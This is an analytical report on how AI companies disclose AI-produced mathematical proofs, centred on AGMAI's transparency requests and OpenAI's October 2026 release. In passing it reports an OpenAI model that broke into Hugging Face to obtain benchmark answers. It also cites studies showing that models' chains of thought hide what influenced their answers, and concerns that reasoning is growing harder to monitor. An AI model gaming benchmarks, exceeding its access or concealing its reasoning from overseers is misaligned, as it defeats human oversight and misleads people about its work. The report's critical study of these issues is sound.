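Each result should then go promptly into a scholarly repository that no AI company controls. AGMAI wants the repository to give each paper a permanent identifier, record every later change and preferably allow comments. OpenAI seems to have added credit for Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa to the Navier–Stokes paper after release. A public record of revisions would show when OpenAI made that change and whether it made others. AGMAI also urges companies not to use mathematical results as marketing for their models.

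AGMAI asks companies to formalize proofs as far as possible. For each formalization, it asks for a separate statement of the theorem, called a "challenge file", which a program called Comparator can check against what the code proves. It would also like data matching each theorem in the paper to its counterpart in Lean. This would help with the problem Xena found in OpenAI's October release, where some of the Lean code did not prove a paper's main result.

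AGMAI does not want companies to delay a result for long while they formalize it. They can release it earlier if they clearly state what remains unchecked. For example, a formalization might assume standard theorems that nobody has yet formalized in Lean.

### Funding

AGMAI argues that companies that release proofs nobody understands have a responsibility to help people understand them, including by providing money. The amount should depend on the importance and complexity of the results, because these determine how much work is left for mathematicians. AGMAI wants existing nonprofit institutions to decide who receives the money, rather than AGMAI itself or the companies, which might steer mathematicians towards whatever their models had just produced.

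The Simons Foundation's programme, which Anthropic and OpenAI help to fund, partly follows this model. According to Torres, the foundation manages an open call for proposals. But the programme's budget is fixed, whereas under AGMAI's principle a company that released twice as many difficult proofs would generally owe more support.

### What the list leaves out

AGMAI's list doesn't require a company to publish a full chain of thought, its agents' messages, or how often the model succeeds when given the same problem again. A company might make 50 attempts and publish a summary of the one that worked. The time and cost should reveal the other 49 if the company includes them in its totals, but AGMAI does not say that it must.

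Woit had proposed asking what data the model learned from, but AGMAI's list doesn't include this question either. The Leiden working group was more concerned about training data. It recommended that mathematical organizations protect authors' rights, and wrote that nobody should use authors' material for training without consent. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, OpenAI could publish everything on AGMAI's list without revealing whether the model had trained on Buckmaster and Alpöge's Codex sessions. Searching the training data would take more work than publishing a prompt or a cost, and AGMAI may have preferred requests that a company could meet quickly.

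AGMAI also does not ask for an outside check of what companies report. Outsiders can run Lean on a proof, but they have to trust the company's count of failures. An inspector with access to the company's logs could confirm that count without making the logs public. For an internal model, such an inspection would be the closest substitute for letting mathematicians run the model themselves.

### Recommendations since September

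On October 22 and 23, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss research in the age of AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) presents the group's ten main recommendations, which call for lasting partnerships, guided by mathematicians, between universities, companies and government agencies. The recommendations do not include asking companies to publish prompts, costs or failures.

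The Harvard group concentrates on how mathematicians should adapt. It supports repositories for AI-generated results, and wants departments to give credit to people who turn a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics. This would help with Cohn's complaint that mathematicians get little in return for that work. The group also proposes that large collaborations list each participant's role, as laboratory scientists do. If companies did this, readers of a paper by "OpenAI" could see who had worked on the investigation and who had only written it up. The group adds that authors remain responsible for their claims even when they use Lean or an AI reviewer.

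One of the group's suggestions relates directly to Tao's fear of secrecy. Mathematicians applying for jobs usually submit a research statement that explains what they plan to work on next. The group suggests that, for now, departments might accept statements that don't mention future plans. It doesn't give a reason. Plans may be hard to make when models are improving so quickly, but the change would also let young mathematicians apply without revealing their best ideas.

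## Why companies withhold reasoning, and what a record of it would show

OpenAI has published shortened chains of thought for the unit distance proof and for ten of its October results, but not the full texts. It gives no reason in its October announcement. AI companies have explained at other times why they hide chains of thought in general, and OpenAI has defended testing internal models on open problems. Some of these arguments are strong, but they mostly justify withholding the full chains of thought, not the prompts or the number of failures.

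### The companies' reasons

OpenAI explained its policy most directly in September 2024, when it released o1, its first model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. It decided to show users only a summary of that chain of thought, for reasons that included user experience and "competitive advantage".

Rivals can use chains of thought as training material. A proof gives a model an example of a correct answer, while a chain of thought also contains examples of choosing an approach, noticing a mistake and starting again. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues showed in *s1* (2025) that a rival needs little of this material. They trained an existing open model on 1,000 questions paired with chains of thought from one of Google's Gemini models, and the trained model beat an early version of o1 on competition mathematics.

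If OpenAI had published the whole chain of thought for the unit distance proof, rivals would have gained one training example, though an unusually good one. If it published a chain for every open problem it tried this autumn, they would gain a collection they probably couldn't produce themselves. Competition is therefore a good reason to limit how many full chains a company releases, but a poor reason to withhold a count of failures, which rivals couldn't use to train a model.

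Critics also think commercial interests explain the secrecy. Portegies, who led the Leiden project, told Scientific American that work on AI proofs often happens in private because there is "a lot of commercial interest". He was speaking as an outsider, but OpenAI's statement about o1 partly supports his explanation.

OpenAI's other main reason in 2024 was safety. It wanted to monitor chains of thought for signs of bad behaviour, such as attempts to manipulate a user. This requires a model to write freely, so OpenAI did not want to train it to make the text presentable, nor did it want to show users the unfiltered text. The argument is serious because a company that published all its models' reasoning would be under pressure to train them to write what readers liked, and the models might learn to leave out whatever readers disliked.

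By contrast, Anthropic let users see the thinking of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an experiment in February 2025, but warned that people might study the text to find ways around the model's safeguards. Three months later, with Claude 4, it began using a smaller model to condense the longest chains of thought.

The security concern is greater for an internal model that can use tools. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* mentions an OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, to get the answers to a benchmark test. The chain of thought from such a run might help an attacker. A mathematician would also want to see it, because it would show that the model had looked up the answers.

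OpenAI said it had monitored and isolated its Navier–Stokes agents and was still working to understand the model behind them, but it did not say that this was why it kept their reasoning private. Most of what the agents wrote about vortices would be of little use to an attacker. The company could remove passages about its own systems and mark each cut.

Another argument is that readers can judge a checked proof without knowing its history. OpenAI came close to making this argument in August, when it said it met the standards expected of human mathematicians, who do not have to describe how they found a proof.

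*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives this some unexpected support. It describes Aletheia, a system in which one part writes a solution, another checks it for errors and a third revises it. The researchers found that a model caught more flaws in its own answer when they separated the answer from the thinking that had produced it. One possible explanation they give is that a long chain of thought lends misleading support to a wrong conclusion. It could mislead a human referee in the same way, so anyone who only wants to know whether a proof is correct may be better off ignoring how the model found it. But Tao wanted the record in order to learn what the models can do and how they do it.

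OpenAI has said the most about why it tests models on mathematics. In May, it called mathematics "a particularly clear testbed for reasoning" because the problems are precise and people can check the proofs. It expects a model that can keep a long argument coherent to be useful in biology, physics, engineering and medicine too. In October, it said it was working to release the model behind its new results so that scientists could use it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Bubeck and Ryu, who now also works at OpenAI, explained on the company's podcast why mathematics had become the key test on the way to artificial general intelligence.

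This is a reasonable answer to AGMAI's request that companies stop such tests, but it does not explain why the company should keep the results to itself. In September, OpenAI wrote that it was important "to inform the world about the pace of AI progress". That is an argument for publishing the failures, because people cannot judge the pace from successes alone.

### What the companies publish about mathematics

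Google DeepMind gave an unusually full account of its work in February 2026. Feng and colleagues published transcripts of Aletheia's prompts and outputs, and proposed that authors attach a "human–AI interaction card" to each paper. They had first asked a group of mathematicians what worried them about AI, and one of the group's main wishes was transparency. The group included Ravi Vakil, who later joined AGMAI.

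A card lists, in order, what people asked and what the model contributed, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. The card for a paper on eigenweights, a family of constants in arithmetic geometry, is very short. A person asked for the constants for one type of mathematical group, then for two more types, and Aletheia answered correctly each time. The card for a paper on networks shows a more even division of work. Gemini Deep Think proved a first inequality, and Aletheia outlined a proof of a harder one. The human authors worked out the details and found simpler proofs for some steps.

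A mathematician can read one of these cards in a minute and learn who supplied the main idea. But a card can leave out failures. The network paper tried the same prompt on other models and found only Aletheia's answer useful. Feng and colleagues mention this in a footnote, not on the card.

They also suggest grading each result on two scales. The first runs from mainly human work, through collaboration, to essentially autonomous work by the AI. The second runs from 0, for negligible novelty, to 4, for a landmark breakthrough. They rated none of their own results above 2, which means publishable in a respectable journal.

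Feng and colleagues counted failures as well. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers it returned as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the problem Erdős meant | 13 |
| At least partly new, as far as the team could tell | 4 |

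Most of the difference between 63 and 13 comes from solutions to a reading of the problem that Erdős plainly did not intend, often a trivial one. A company that announced "63 correct solutions" would have told the truth but badly misled its readers. The team's experts thought none of the four new results was enough for a research paper on its own.

This openness had limits. Feng and colleagues reported the computation used for their First Proof answers only as multiples of what an earlier solution used, so readers cannot work out how much money it cost. Three of their papers came from a wider set of tests on research problems, and the researchers say only that Aletheia made no progress on most of those problems. They searched its reasoning logs themselves to check that it had not copied four answers from the literature. The company also had less to protect, since Aletheia had not solved a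 famous problem.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI can be compared directly because both attempted First Proof, a set of ten research problems. DeepMind pasted in the organizers' problem statements unchanged and ran Aletheia twice. Aletheia answered six of the ten, and most of the experts consulted on each answer judged it correct. Feng and colleagues complained that OpenAI had used "undisclosed human guidance" on the same problems. That seems slightly unfair, because OpenAI had described the main kinds of help by the time Feng and colleagues revised their paper, though it hadn't said which problems got which kind.

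Later in the year the companies partly reversed positions. First Proof's organizers set stricter rules for a second round, and Scientific American reported that OpenAI was the only AI company to accept them, alongside three academic groups. Google DeepMind had also taken over a year to publish AlphaProof's methods. Each company seems to decide case by case how much to disclose.

Anthropic has been less open in at least one case. When Claude found new examples of elliptic curves, an outsider had to work out which existing methods the examples relied on. A card listing the prompts and the main steps would have saved that person much of the work.

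OpenAI has also shared unsummarized chains of thought privately. In 2025 it gave the research group Epoch AI 29 that an earlier model, o3-mini-high, had written while working on hard mathematics problems. Fourteen mathematicians studied them to learn how the model reasoned and where it fell short. OpenAI could share a newer model's chains under a confidentiality agreement, which would largely address its concerns about rivals and security.

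### What the unit distance reasoning shows

The unit distance result is a good test of what readers can learn from a chain of thought, because several mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, wrote about both the proof and the reasoning behind it in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*.

Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid, in which each point (a, b) can be treated as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Many differences between these numbers can have the same length. For example, 3 + 4i and 5 both have length 5, because 3² + 4² = 5² + 0². Erdős chose a length that arises in many such ways and shrank the grid to make that length 1. This gave about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured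 that no arrangement could give substantially more pairs.

OpenAI's model replaced the numbers a + bi with numbers from more complicated systems called number fields. Each number field has a degree, which roughly measures how much larger it is than the ordinary fractions. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to take more and more points from one field. Will Sawin of Princeton University explains in the remarks that this gives Erdős's own bound for every field, so there is no sign that changing the field helps. The model instead fixed the size of the region the points come from and let the degree of the field grow. This gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number, which disproves the conjecture.

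All of that is in the proof. Readers of the chain of thought learned several further things.

Arul Shankar reports that a large majority of the model's thoughts were attempts to build a counterexample, although most experts believed Erdős's conjecture. Gowers had thought a little about the problem and says it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. The finished proof contains only the counterexample, so a reader could not tell whether the model had looked for one from the start or had spent most of its time trying to prove the conjecture.

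They could also see roughly where the search changed direction. Shankar describes the model moving quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics until it reached a paragraph beginning "Suppose optimistically that", then working quite methodically towards the proof. In an earlier passage, the model had considered whether complicated algebraic arrangements might be a source of counterexamples and wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look." A student could learn from this how someone might think to try number fields on a problem about points in the plane. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample himself, using fields of bounded degree. He had also thought of using fields of growing degree, but found that approach "very scary" because it often doesn't work out.

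The chain of thought also contained evidence of where the proof's ideas came from. Victor Wang writes that it probably shows the model using papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna on towers of number fields, in which each field contains the one before. Melanie Matchett Wood, who later joined AGMAI, points out that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work. Readers could not have told from the proof alone whether the model had used that work or found the same ideas independently.

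The reasoning did little to explain why the model built its towers in steps of three. The mathematicians found that steps of two made the argument slightly simpler. They searched the reasoning for an explanation and found only a single line about "nuisances" that arise with steps of two, and they still describe the choice as unclear.

Gowers suggests measuring how hard a proof is to find by the shortest list of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For this proof, his first two hints are "look for a counterexample" and "take the best known construction and generalize it". For the next, he turned to Sawin, who suggested trying fields of growing degree while keeping the size of the primes bounded. With the prompt and the chain of thought, mathematicians could check whether the model came up with each of these ideas itself. That would be much more useful than a general statement that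 the model worked "autonomously".

How far readers can trust these lessons depends on how OpenAI shortened the text. OpenAI calls what it published "an abridged version" of the chain of thought, which suggests that it cut passages and kept the rest. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* calls it a "rewritten summary". If OpenAI only made cuts, the line about number fields is the model's own, but if it rewrote the text, a person or another model may have added the neat phrasing and the sense of direction. Shankar's point about the majority of the thoughts would also be weaker if he was reading a shortened version, because OpenAI could have cut the dull attempts to prove the conjecture.

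The same doubt applies to October's ten summaries. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) object that OpenAI calls them "reasoning traces", a term that normally means the text a model wrote while working. They are right to object, because a reader who expects a trace will take a summary with no wrong turns as evidence that the model made none.

Length is not a good excuse for shortening the unit distance chain of thought. The model wrote hundreds of pages, according to Scientific American, and specialists regularly read papers that long. Ochigame, of the Leiden group, said OpenAI had "disclosed nothing" about its methods, prompts, training data or computing resources, according to a New York Times quotation repeated in Smithsonian magazine. This is too harsh about the methods, since OpenAI had published the shortened chain and a chart of the model's success rate with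 different amounts of computing.

### Whether a full chain of thought would show the method

Even a complete chain of thought may leave out something that influenced the answer. In his remarks, Gowers wonders whether a lot of "actual thought" goes on behind each step the model writes down. The model does a great deal of calculation to produce each word, and none of it appears in the text.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor had chosen a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%.

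This matters to the dispute over human help. If an OpenAI employee suggested a method in a prompt, the model might use it without mentioning the suggestion, and someone who read only the chain of thought would credit the model with the idea. Companies could prevent this by also publishing the prompt, which is short and of little use to rivals. There is no such remedy for ideas that the model learned in training and might reproduce without attribution. Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism" and admit that searching Aletheia's logs could not rule it out.

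In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, so the stated argument could not have been the real reason for at least one of the answers. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its thinking. On problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, the team also found models using illogical steps to make a guess look like a proof.

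Chen's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet look much worse than Arcuschin's because her team counted only cases in which a hint had changed the answer, while Arcuschin's team put no hints in the questions. All these models are well over a year old, and none could have proved a major theorem.

A model's written reasoning is probably more reliable for a long proof than for a quiz question. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, distinguishes reasoning that a model writes to justify an answer from reasoning that it needs to reach one. A model can pick option B in a quiz without writing anything down, but it probably cannot build a tower of number fields with the right properties without writing down intermediate results. Its chain of thought is therefore likely to be a good record of the calculations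 and dead ends, but a much poorer record of why the model thought of an idea.

Newer models may write out less of their reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that models' reasoning would keep getting harder to monitor, Axios reports. Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, which OpenAI says was not intentional. The Information reported that a new technique for improving performance may have made the model's reasoning less transparent, but OpenAI disputes that. Nobody has published figures on how this affects proofs. But the model that solved Navier–Stokes is more capable than Astra, so its chains of thought may be less informative than the one for unit distance.

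### How anyone could read the work of 10,000 agents

Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. For each of these, a reader would have only one chain of thought to read. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens. Even 1 million tokens would take about 50 hours to read, which is a lot for a minor result but reasonable for one that a specialist cares about.

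Reading the agents' 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, however, would take one person more than 3,000 years of full-time work. The 2.7 million messages alone would take over 20 years at a minute each. If the 10,000 agents that found the proof had written one chain each, a study with the same ratio of mathematicians to chains as Epoch AI's would need nearly 5,000 mathematicians.

Readers would therefore need AI to search the record. A good method would be to work backwards from the finished proof. For each main lemma, a model could find the first message that stated it, then the messages or web pages where the agent got the idea, and so on back to the original prompt. This would produce a family tree of the proof with a few hundred entries. Most of the 2.7 million messages would be left out because they contributed nothing to the final argument.

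Each entry in such a tree would need a link to the original message so that readers could check it. Without the links, they would again have only a summary the company had produced with its own tools. An outside mathematician could also choose a few lemmas and trace them independently in the full logs. The tree would still miss most of the failed approaches, so someone would have to group those separately, perhaps by the step at which each one failed.

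OpenAI could start by publishing its follow-up prompts, a shorter record that it already has. These prompts carried the most useful ideas from each group of agents into the next round. OpenAI offered to show its prompts to Buckmaster and Alpöge, so it evidently thought that at least some outsiders could see them.

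## OpenAI's October 2026 release compared with the requests

On October 6, 2026, a week after AGMAI published its requests, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems in mathematics. OpenAI said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice, so the release is a good test of how much a company will disclose after mathematicians tell it what they want.

### What OpenAI released

The manuscripts come from the internal model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The company put the manuscripts in its own repository on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

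Leech and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) and solved special cases of another 27% (about 100). The remaining 37 or 38 problems fit neither description.

The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, where the real part is 1/2. OpenAI's 199-page paper proves that none has a real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, that none has a real part below 1/8. This rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip, whereas mathematicians had previously ruled them out only in a narrowing sliver. It also means that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8).

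Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result "without also getting RH".

### Ten prompts for 372 results

Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Scientific American that almost all the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues object that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results. Both can be true, because OpenAI's statement described how it had used prompts, not what they said.

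If OpenAI's description is right, its reasons for withholding the other prompts look weak. In the Navier–Stokes effort, the prompts changed from round to round and the agents sent each other millions of messages, so a full record would have been enormous. In October, a single prompt would usually contain all the help a person gave the model on a problem, and a few hundred prompts would make a fairly short document. If OpenAI used the same wording each time and changed only the problem, it could publish the wording once and attach a list of problems. If some prompts also contained a hint or a recent paper, readers would want to know which ones, and they cannot learn that from ten examples.

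"A single prompt to a single agent" also leaves open how many agents received the same prompt. A company could send one prompt to 100 agents that work separately, keep the one correct proof, and truthfully say that it came from one prompt and one agent.

Constantin reports that two results did not follow the standard procedure. One is the zeta function paper, which a person edited for readability. The other proves the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium problems, for a class of geometric objects called CM abelian varieties. OpenAI gave no figure for the computing used on the zeta function proof, so Leech and colleagues had to guess from OpenAI's remark that it needed far more than the others. OpenAI deserves credit for pointing out the exceptions, but its general description of the release does not cover them, and they are among the results whose history mathematicians would most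 like to know.

### The release against AGMAI's list

OpenAI openly rejected AGMAI's first request, that companies stop testing advanced problems on internal models. The table covers what *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* asks of companies that release results anyway.

| Request | Verdict | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | Partly met | Identified the model only as the one behind its Navier–Stokes proof |
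| Prompts | Partly met | Published them for ten results |
| Reasoning | Partly met | Published summaries for the same ten results |
| Time | Partly met | Gave one average, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Cost | Partly met | Gave the same average, with no price |
| Problem selection | Apparently not met | Did not explain in its announcement how it chose the problems |
| Failures | Partly met | Gave the approximate number of problems attempted |
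| Repository | Not met | Used a repository that it controls, though old versions stay public |
| Formalization | Partly met | Released Lean proofs of about 300 main results and promised more |
| Citations | Partly met | Cited some earlier work and promised to do better in future releases |
| Funding | Partly met | Promised to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI partly met AGMAI's request for prompts and at least a summarized chain of thought for every result, providing them for under 3% of the families. In August, OpenAI had published a model's account of its thinking for each of ten results. In October it again published ten accounts, although it had 37 times as many results.

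The October release did improve on the August one by including the number of attempted problems, which Willison had noticed was missing in August. OpenAI supplied it a month after Tao's complaint and a week after AGMAI's list, and said that it was publishing such details "to promote scientific transparency and openness".

OpenAI answered the requests for time and cost with a single figure, an average of three hours per result. The average doesn't show how much the time varied between results. If 370 of the results had taken one hour each, the other two could have taken 373 hours each and the average would still be three. Subscribers can buy three hours of ChatGPT Pro but not of the internal model. The figure also measures computing, so it doesn't show how long anyone waited for an answer.

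Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that three Pro hours would cost between $100 and $1,000. At those prices, the 372 results cost between $37,000 and $372,000 in total, a small fraction of the millions OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes. But the average covers only the problems that produced results. If the model used as much computing on each of the 4,000 problems, the total would be between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each family of results. The total could be even higher, because an agent that finds a proof can stop early, while one that fails may use all the time it has.

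OpenAI says it is still looking for a community-hosted alternative that meets AGMAI's guidelines, which more or less concedes the point about the repository. It did adopt one useful part of the request, since every earlier version of a paper will stay public, according to Constantin.

AGMAI asked OpenAI to search the literature and cite the people whose ideas the proofs use. Constantin reports that each paper has its own citation block, but such a block normally tells other people how to cite that paper, so the entry on citations could easily mislead. Volunteers have been adding missing citations to the October papers, which shows that OpenAI had not finished the work AGMAI requested.

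The share of formalized results depends on what one counts. Leech and colleagues put it at 42% of the results, but that figure is a share of manuscripts. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Verge, reports that OpenAI said it had formalized 300 main results from 719 manuscripts. If each of the 300 belonged to a different family, they would cover about four-fifths of the families, but they may well be concentrated in fewer families. The Xena blog counts 290, which falls to about 252, or 35% of the manuscripts, without the Lean theorems that do not prove a paper's main result.

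OpenAI did not name a funding amount or say whether it would let existing nonprofit institutions choose the projects, as AGMAI wanted.

### Why 372 out of 4,000 is not a success rate

Leech and colleagues divide 372 families by 4,000 problems, which gives 9.3%. They call this "insanely impressive" but lower than the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Counting manuscripts instead of families gives 18%. Neither figure is a success rate, because families and manuscripts are not the same units as problems.

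Suppose a company gives a model ten problems. One theorem settles three of them, and the model writes it up in one paper. A fourth, harder problem takes four papers to solve, and the model fails on the other six. The model solved four of the ten problems, so its success rate was 40%. Dividing the two families of results by the ten problems would give 20%, and dividing the five papers by the ten problems would give 50%.

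Something like this probably happened in October. Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers is the question of whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The model's proof that no algorithm can do this depends on two other new papers in the release. Counting those papers as separate successes would be reasonable if OpenAI had asked the model about them separately, but misleading if the model wrote them only as steps towards the main proof.

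Calculating a real success rate would require matching each result to the problems OpenAI had set and deciding what counts as a success. If every family matched exactly one problem, the rate would be about 5.9% for full solutions and 8.4% with special cases included. Even then, the second figure would be hard to interpret, because a special case can cover most of a problem or only a small part of it.

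The choice of problems matters just as much, because the same model could have scored both 45% and 9.3% if OpenAI drew up the two lists differently. For example, a model that solved 45% of 250 carefully chosen problems and 7% of 3,750 others would solve about 375 of the 4,000, or roughly 9%. OpenAI might have picked problems that looked promising for the first list, or left out ones that nobody could state precisely. Without knowing how OpenAI chose its problems, readers can't tell whether the model did worse in October or faced a harder list.

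A fixed public list avoids some of this trouble. Leech and colleagues count apparent proofs of 90 problems from a list of 500 that AI models rated as the most important in mathematics. Anyone can look up the list and check which problems the release covers. The apparent proofs cover 18% of the list, but this isn't a success rate, because OpenAI hasn't said how many of the 500 problems the model tried.

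OpenAI could answer most of these questions by publishing a spreadsheet with one row for each of the 4,000 problems, listing its field and source, the number of attempts, the computing used and the outcome. Readers could then compare success rates in number theory and topology, or for old and new problems, even if OpenAI left out the names of the unsolved problems.

### How repeated attempts change the picture

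A count of problems also leaves out how many times the model tried each one. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, and makes n independent attempts, its chance of solving the problem at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If p were 1% for all 4,000 problems, a company that ran the model once on each would expect to solve 40, while one that ran it 100 times on each would expect to solve more than 2,500. Both could say that each solution came from one agent.

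The calculation also works in reverse. If we assume for simplicity that the model solved 9.3% of its problems and that all of them were equally hard, its chance of success on each attempt was 9.3% with one attempt per problem, about 1% with ten, and about 0.1% with 100. The difference matters a lot to a mathematician who plans to ask the model about a lemma only once or twice.

Real attempts are not independent, though, and real problems are not equally hard. A model may go wrong in the same place every time. Suppose it has a 10% chance on one problem in ten and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate on a single attempt is again 1%. After 100 attempts it will almost certainly have solved every problem in the first group, but its total will stop at 10% instead of rising to 63%. More computing would therefore soon stop helping, unlike in the first example. Only the company can tell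 which example is closer to the truth, because that depends on how often the model succeeds when it repeats each problem. OpenAI published a chart of these success rates for the unit distance problem in May.

The number of attempts also affects how much readers should trust the proofs. Suppose the process a company uses to discard bad proofs wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of them. With one attempt at each of 4,000 problems, about four bad proofs would get through. With 100 attempts at each, the number would be close to 400, which is more than the number of families OpenAI released. A correct Lean proof of the main theorem removes nearly all of this risk. For a paper without one, readers have to rely on the company's checking process, and a count of attempts would help them judge how many bad proofs that process had to catch.

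### Errors found since the release

OpenAI warned that some results without a formal version could have problems and promised to fix them quickly. Signal Desk reported that by October 8 the company had revised more than a dozen manuscripts and removed three over a sign error, which is why The Verge counted 719 manuscripts rather than 722. Two days later, Leech and colleagues put the number of repaired proofs at 14.

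Seventeen papers out of 722 is about 2.4%. If all 17 were among the 420 or so without a formalized main result, the share there would be 4%. Leech and colleagues reasonably say that such repairs are normal in frontier research, and a human author might well take longer to correct a mistake. But these early counts are probably too low. Scientific American expected mathematicians to need months to work through the results, so hardly anyone could have read most of the papers by October 10. Constantin reports that an unnamed mathematician who had worked on the Navier–Stokes equations also doubted that OpenAI had checked all the results properly.

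Some of the manuscripts depend on each other, so a single mistake can affect several papers. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem is 62 pages long and relies on two other papers, which a referee would also have to check. If each of the three had an independent 95% chance of being correct, the main result would have an 86% chance of standing as written. Four other papers in the release cite the zeta function result, which has a Lean proof that a second group has also checked. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's standard definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mismatch between the code and the claim.

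### How mathematicians responded

Many mathematicians were astonished. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that one of the proofs would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026). In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of the zeta function result as "complete science fiction". He added that people could say a lot about AI companies' behaviour, but mathematical research would have to change enormously now that such models existed.

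Roman Sauer found his favourite technique in OpenAI's release. It replaces a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another paper. He wrote on Proofs and Prompts that the technique and both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned.

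Sauer's reaction shows that the release could be useful even to someone whose ideas it draws on, since he could learn from the proofs alone that his technique applies more widely than he had known. To learn how the model came to try the technique on two such different problems, he would need the model's reasoning, which OpenAI summarized for only ten results. Other mathematicians began building on the release almost at once. By October 10, Leech and colleagues could point to a further paper that followed up the zeta function result.

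AGMAI, a group of mathematicians advising OpenAI, responded coolly. According to Constantin, the group called the release "the beginning, not the completion" of the work and warned that research on internal models "risks creating a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". OpenAI had mentioned the group's advice prominently, which may have led some readers to think that AGMAI approved of the release. AGMAI had tried to prevent this in September by stating on its website that it has no power to make decisions at any AI company and that each company is responsible for its own decisions.

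The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) went much further, urging mathematicians on October 7 to "discontinue their work with OpenAI". It called the release of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power with no scholarship in it. It said mathematicians had not asked for this work and rejected the idea that the release advances their subject. Tao published the statement as a guest post on his blog the same day without comment, so it is unclear how much of it he agrees with.

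AHM's claim that nobody asked for 722 manuscripts at once is well supported. Mathematicians publish open problems hoping somebody will solve them, but few would have chosen to receive hundreds of solutions in one evening. AHM's claim that the release does not advance mathematics is much harder to defend. Specialists who had good reason to be sceptical called some of the results extraordinary, and some of them had begun using the results within days.

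The case for a boycott depends partly on whether talking to OpenAI achieves anything, and the October release contains evidence for both sides. After AGMAI advised it, OpenAI published a count of attempted problems, kept old versions of its papers and promised funding. It also kept testing its internal model on open problems, although AGMAI's first request was that it stop. A mathematician who cares most about disclosure could reasonably conclude that the advice had worked a little and might work better next time. AHM cares more about who does mathematics and why. Its statement does not mention prompts, costs or failures, so even a complete record of all 4,000 problems would probably not have changed its view.

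## Whether a machine-checked proof is enough without its method

Some mathematicians used OpenAI's October results within days, with little more than the papers to go on. This fits the view that a correct proof already contains its method, because anyone can study the proof, work out the trick and use it elsewhere without knowing the prompts and dead ends that led to it. By contrast, Collas (2026) calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding its product. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, says that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain what they did, and which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. Lean code doesn't mark which steps are new.

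Part of the disagreement comes from the word "method", which can mean the technique used in a proof or the way someone found the proof. Readers can in principle work out the technique from any correct proof, though it may take a day or several years. They usually can't tell from the proof how someone found it.

### The Jacobian counterexample

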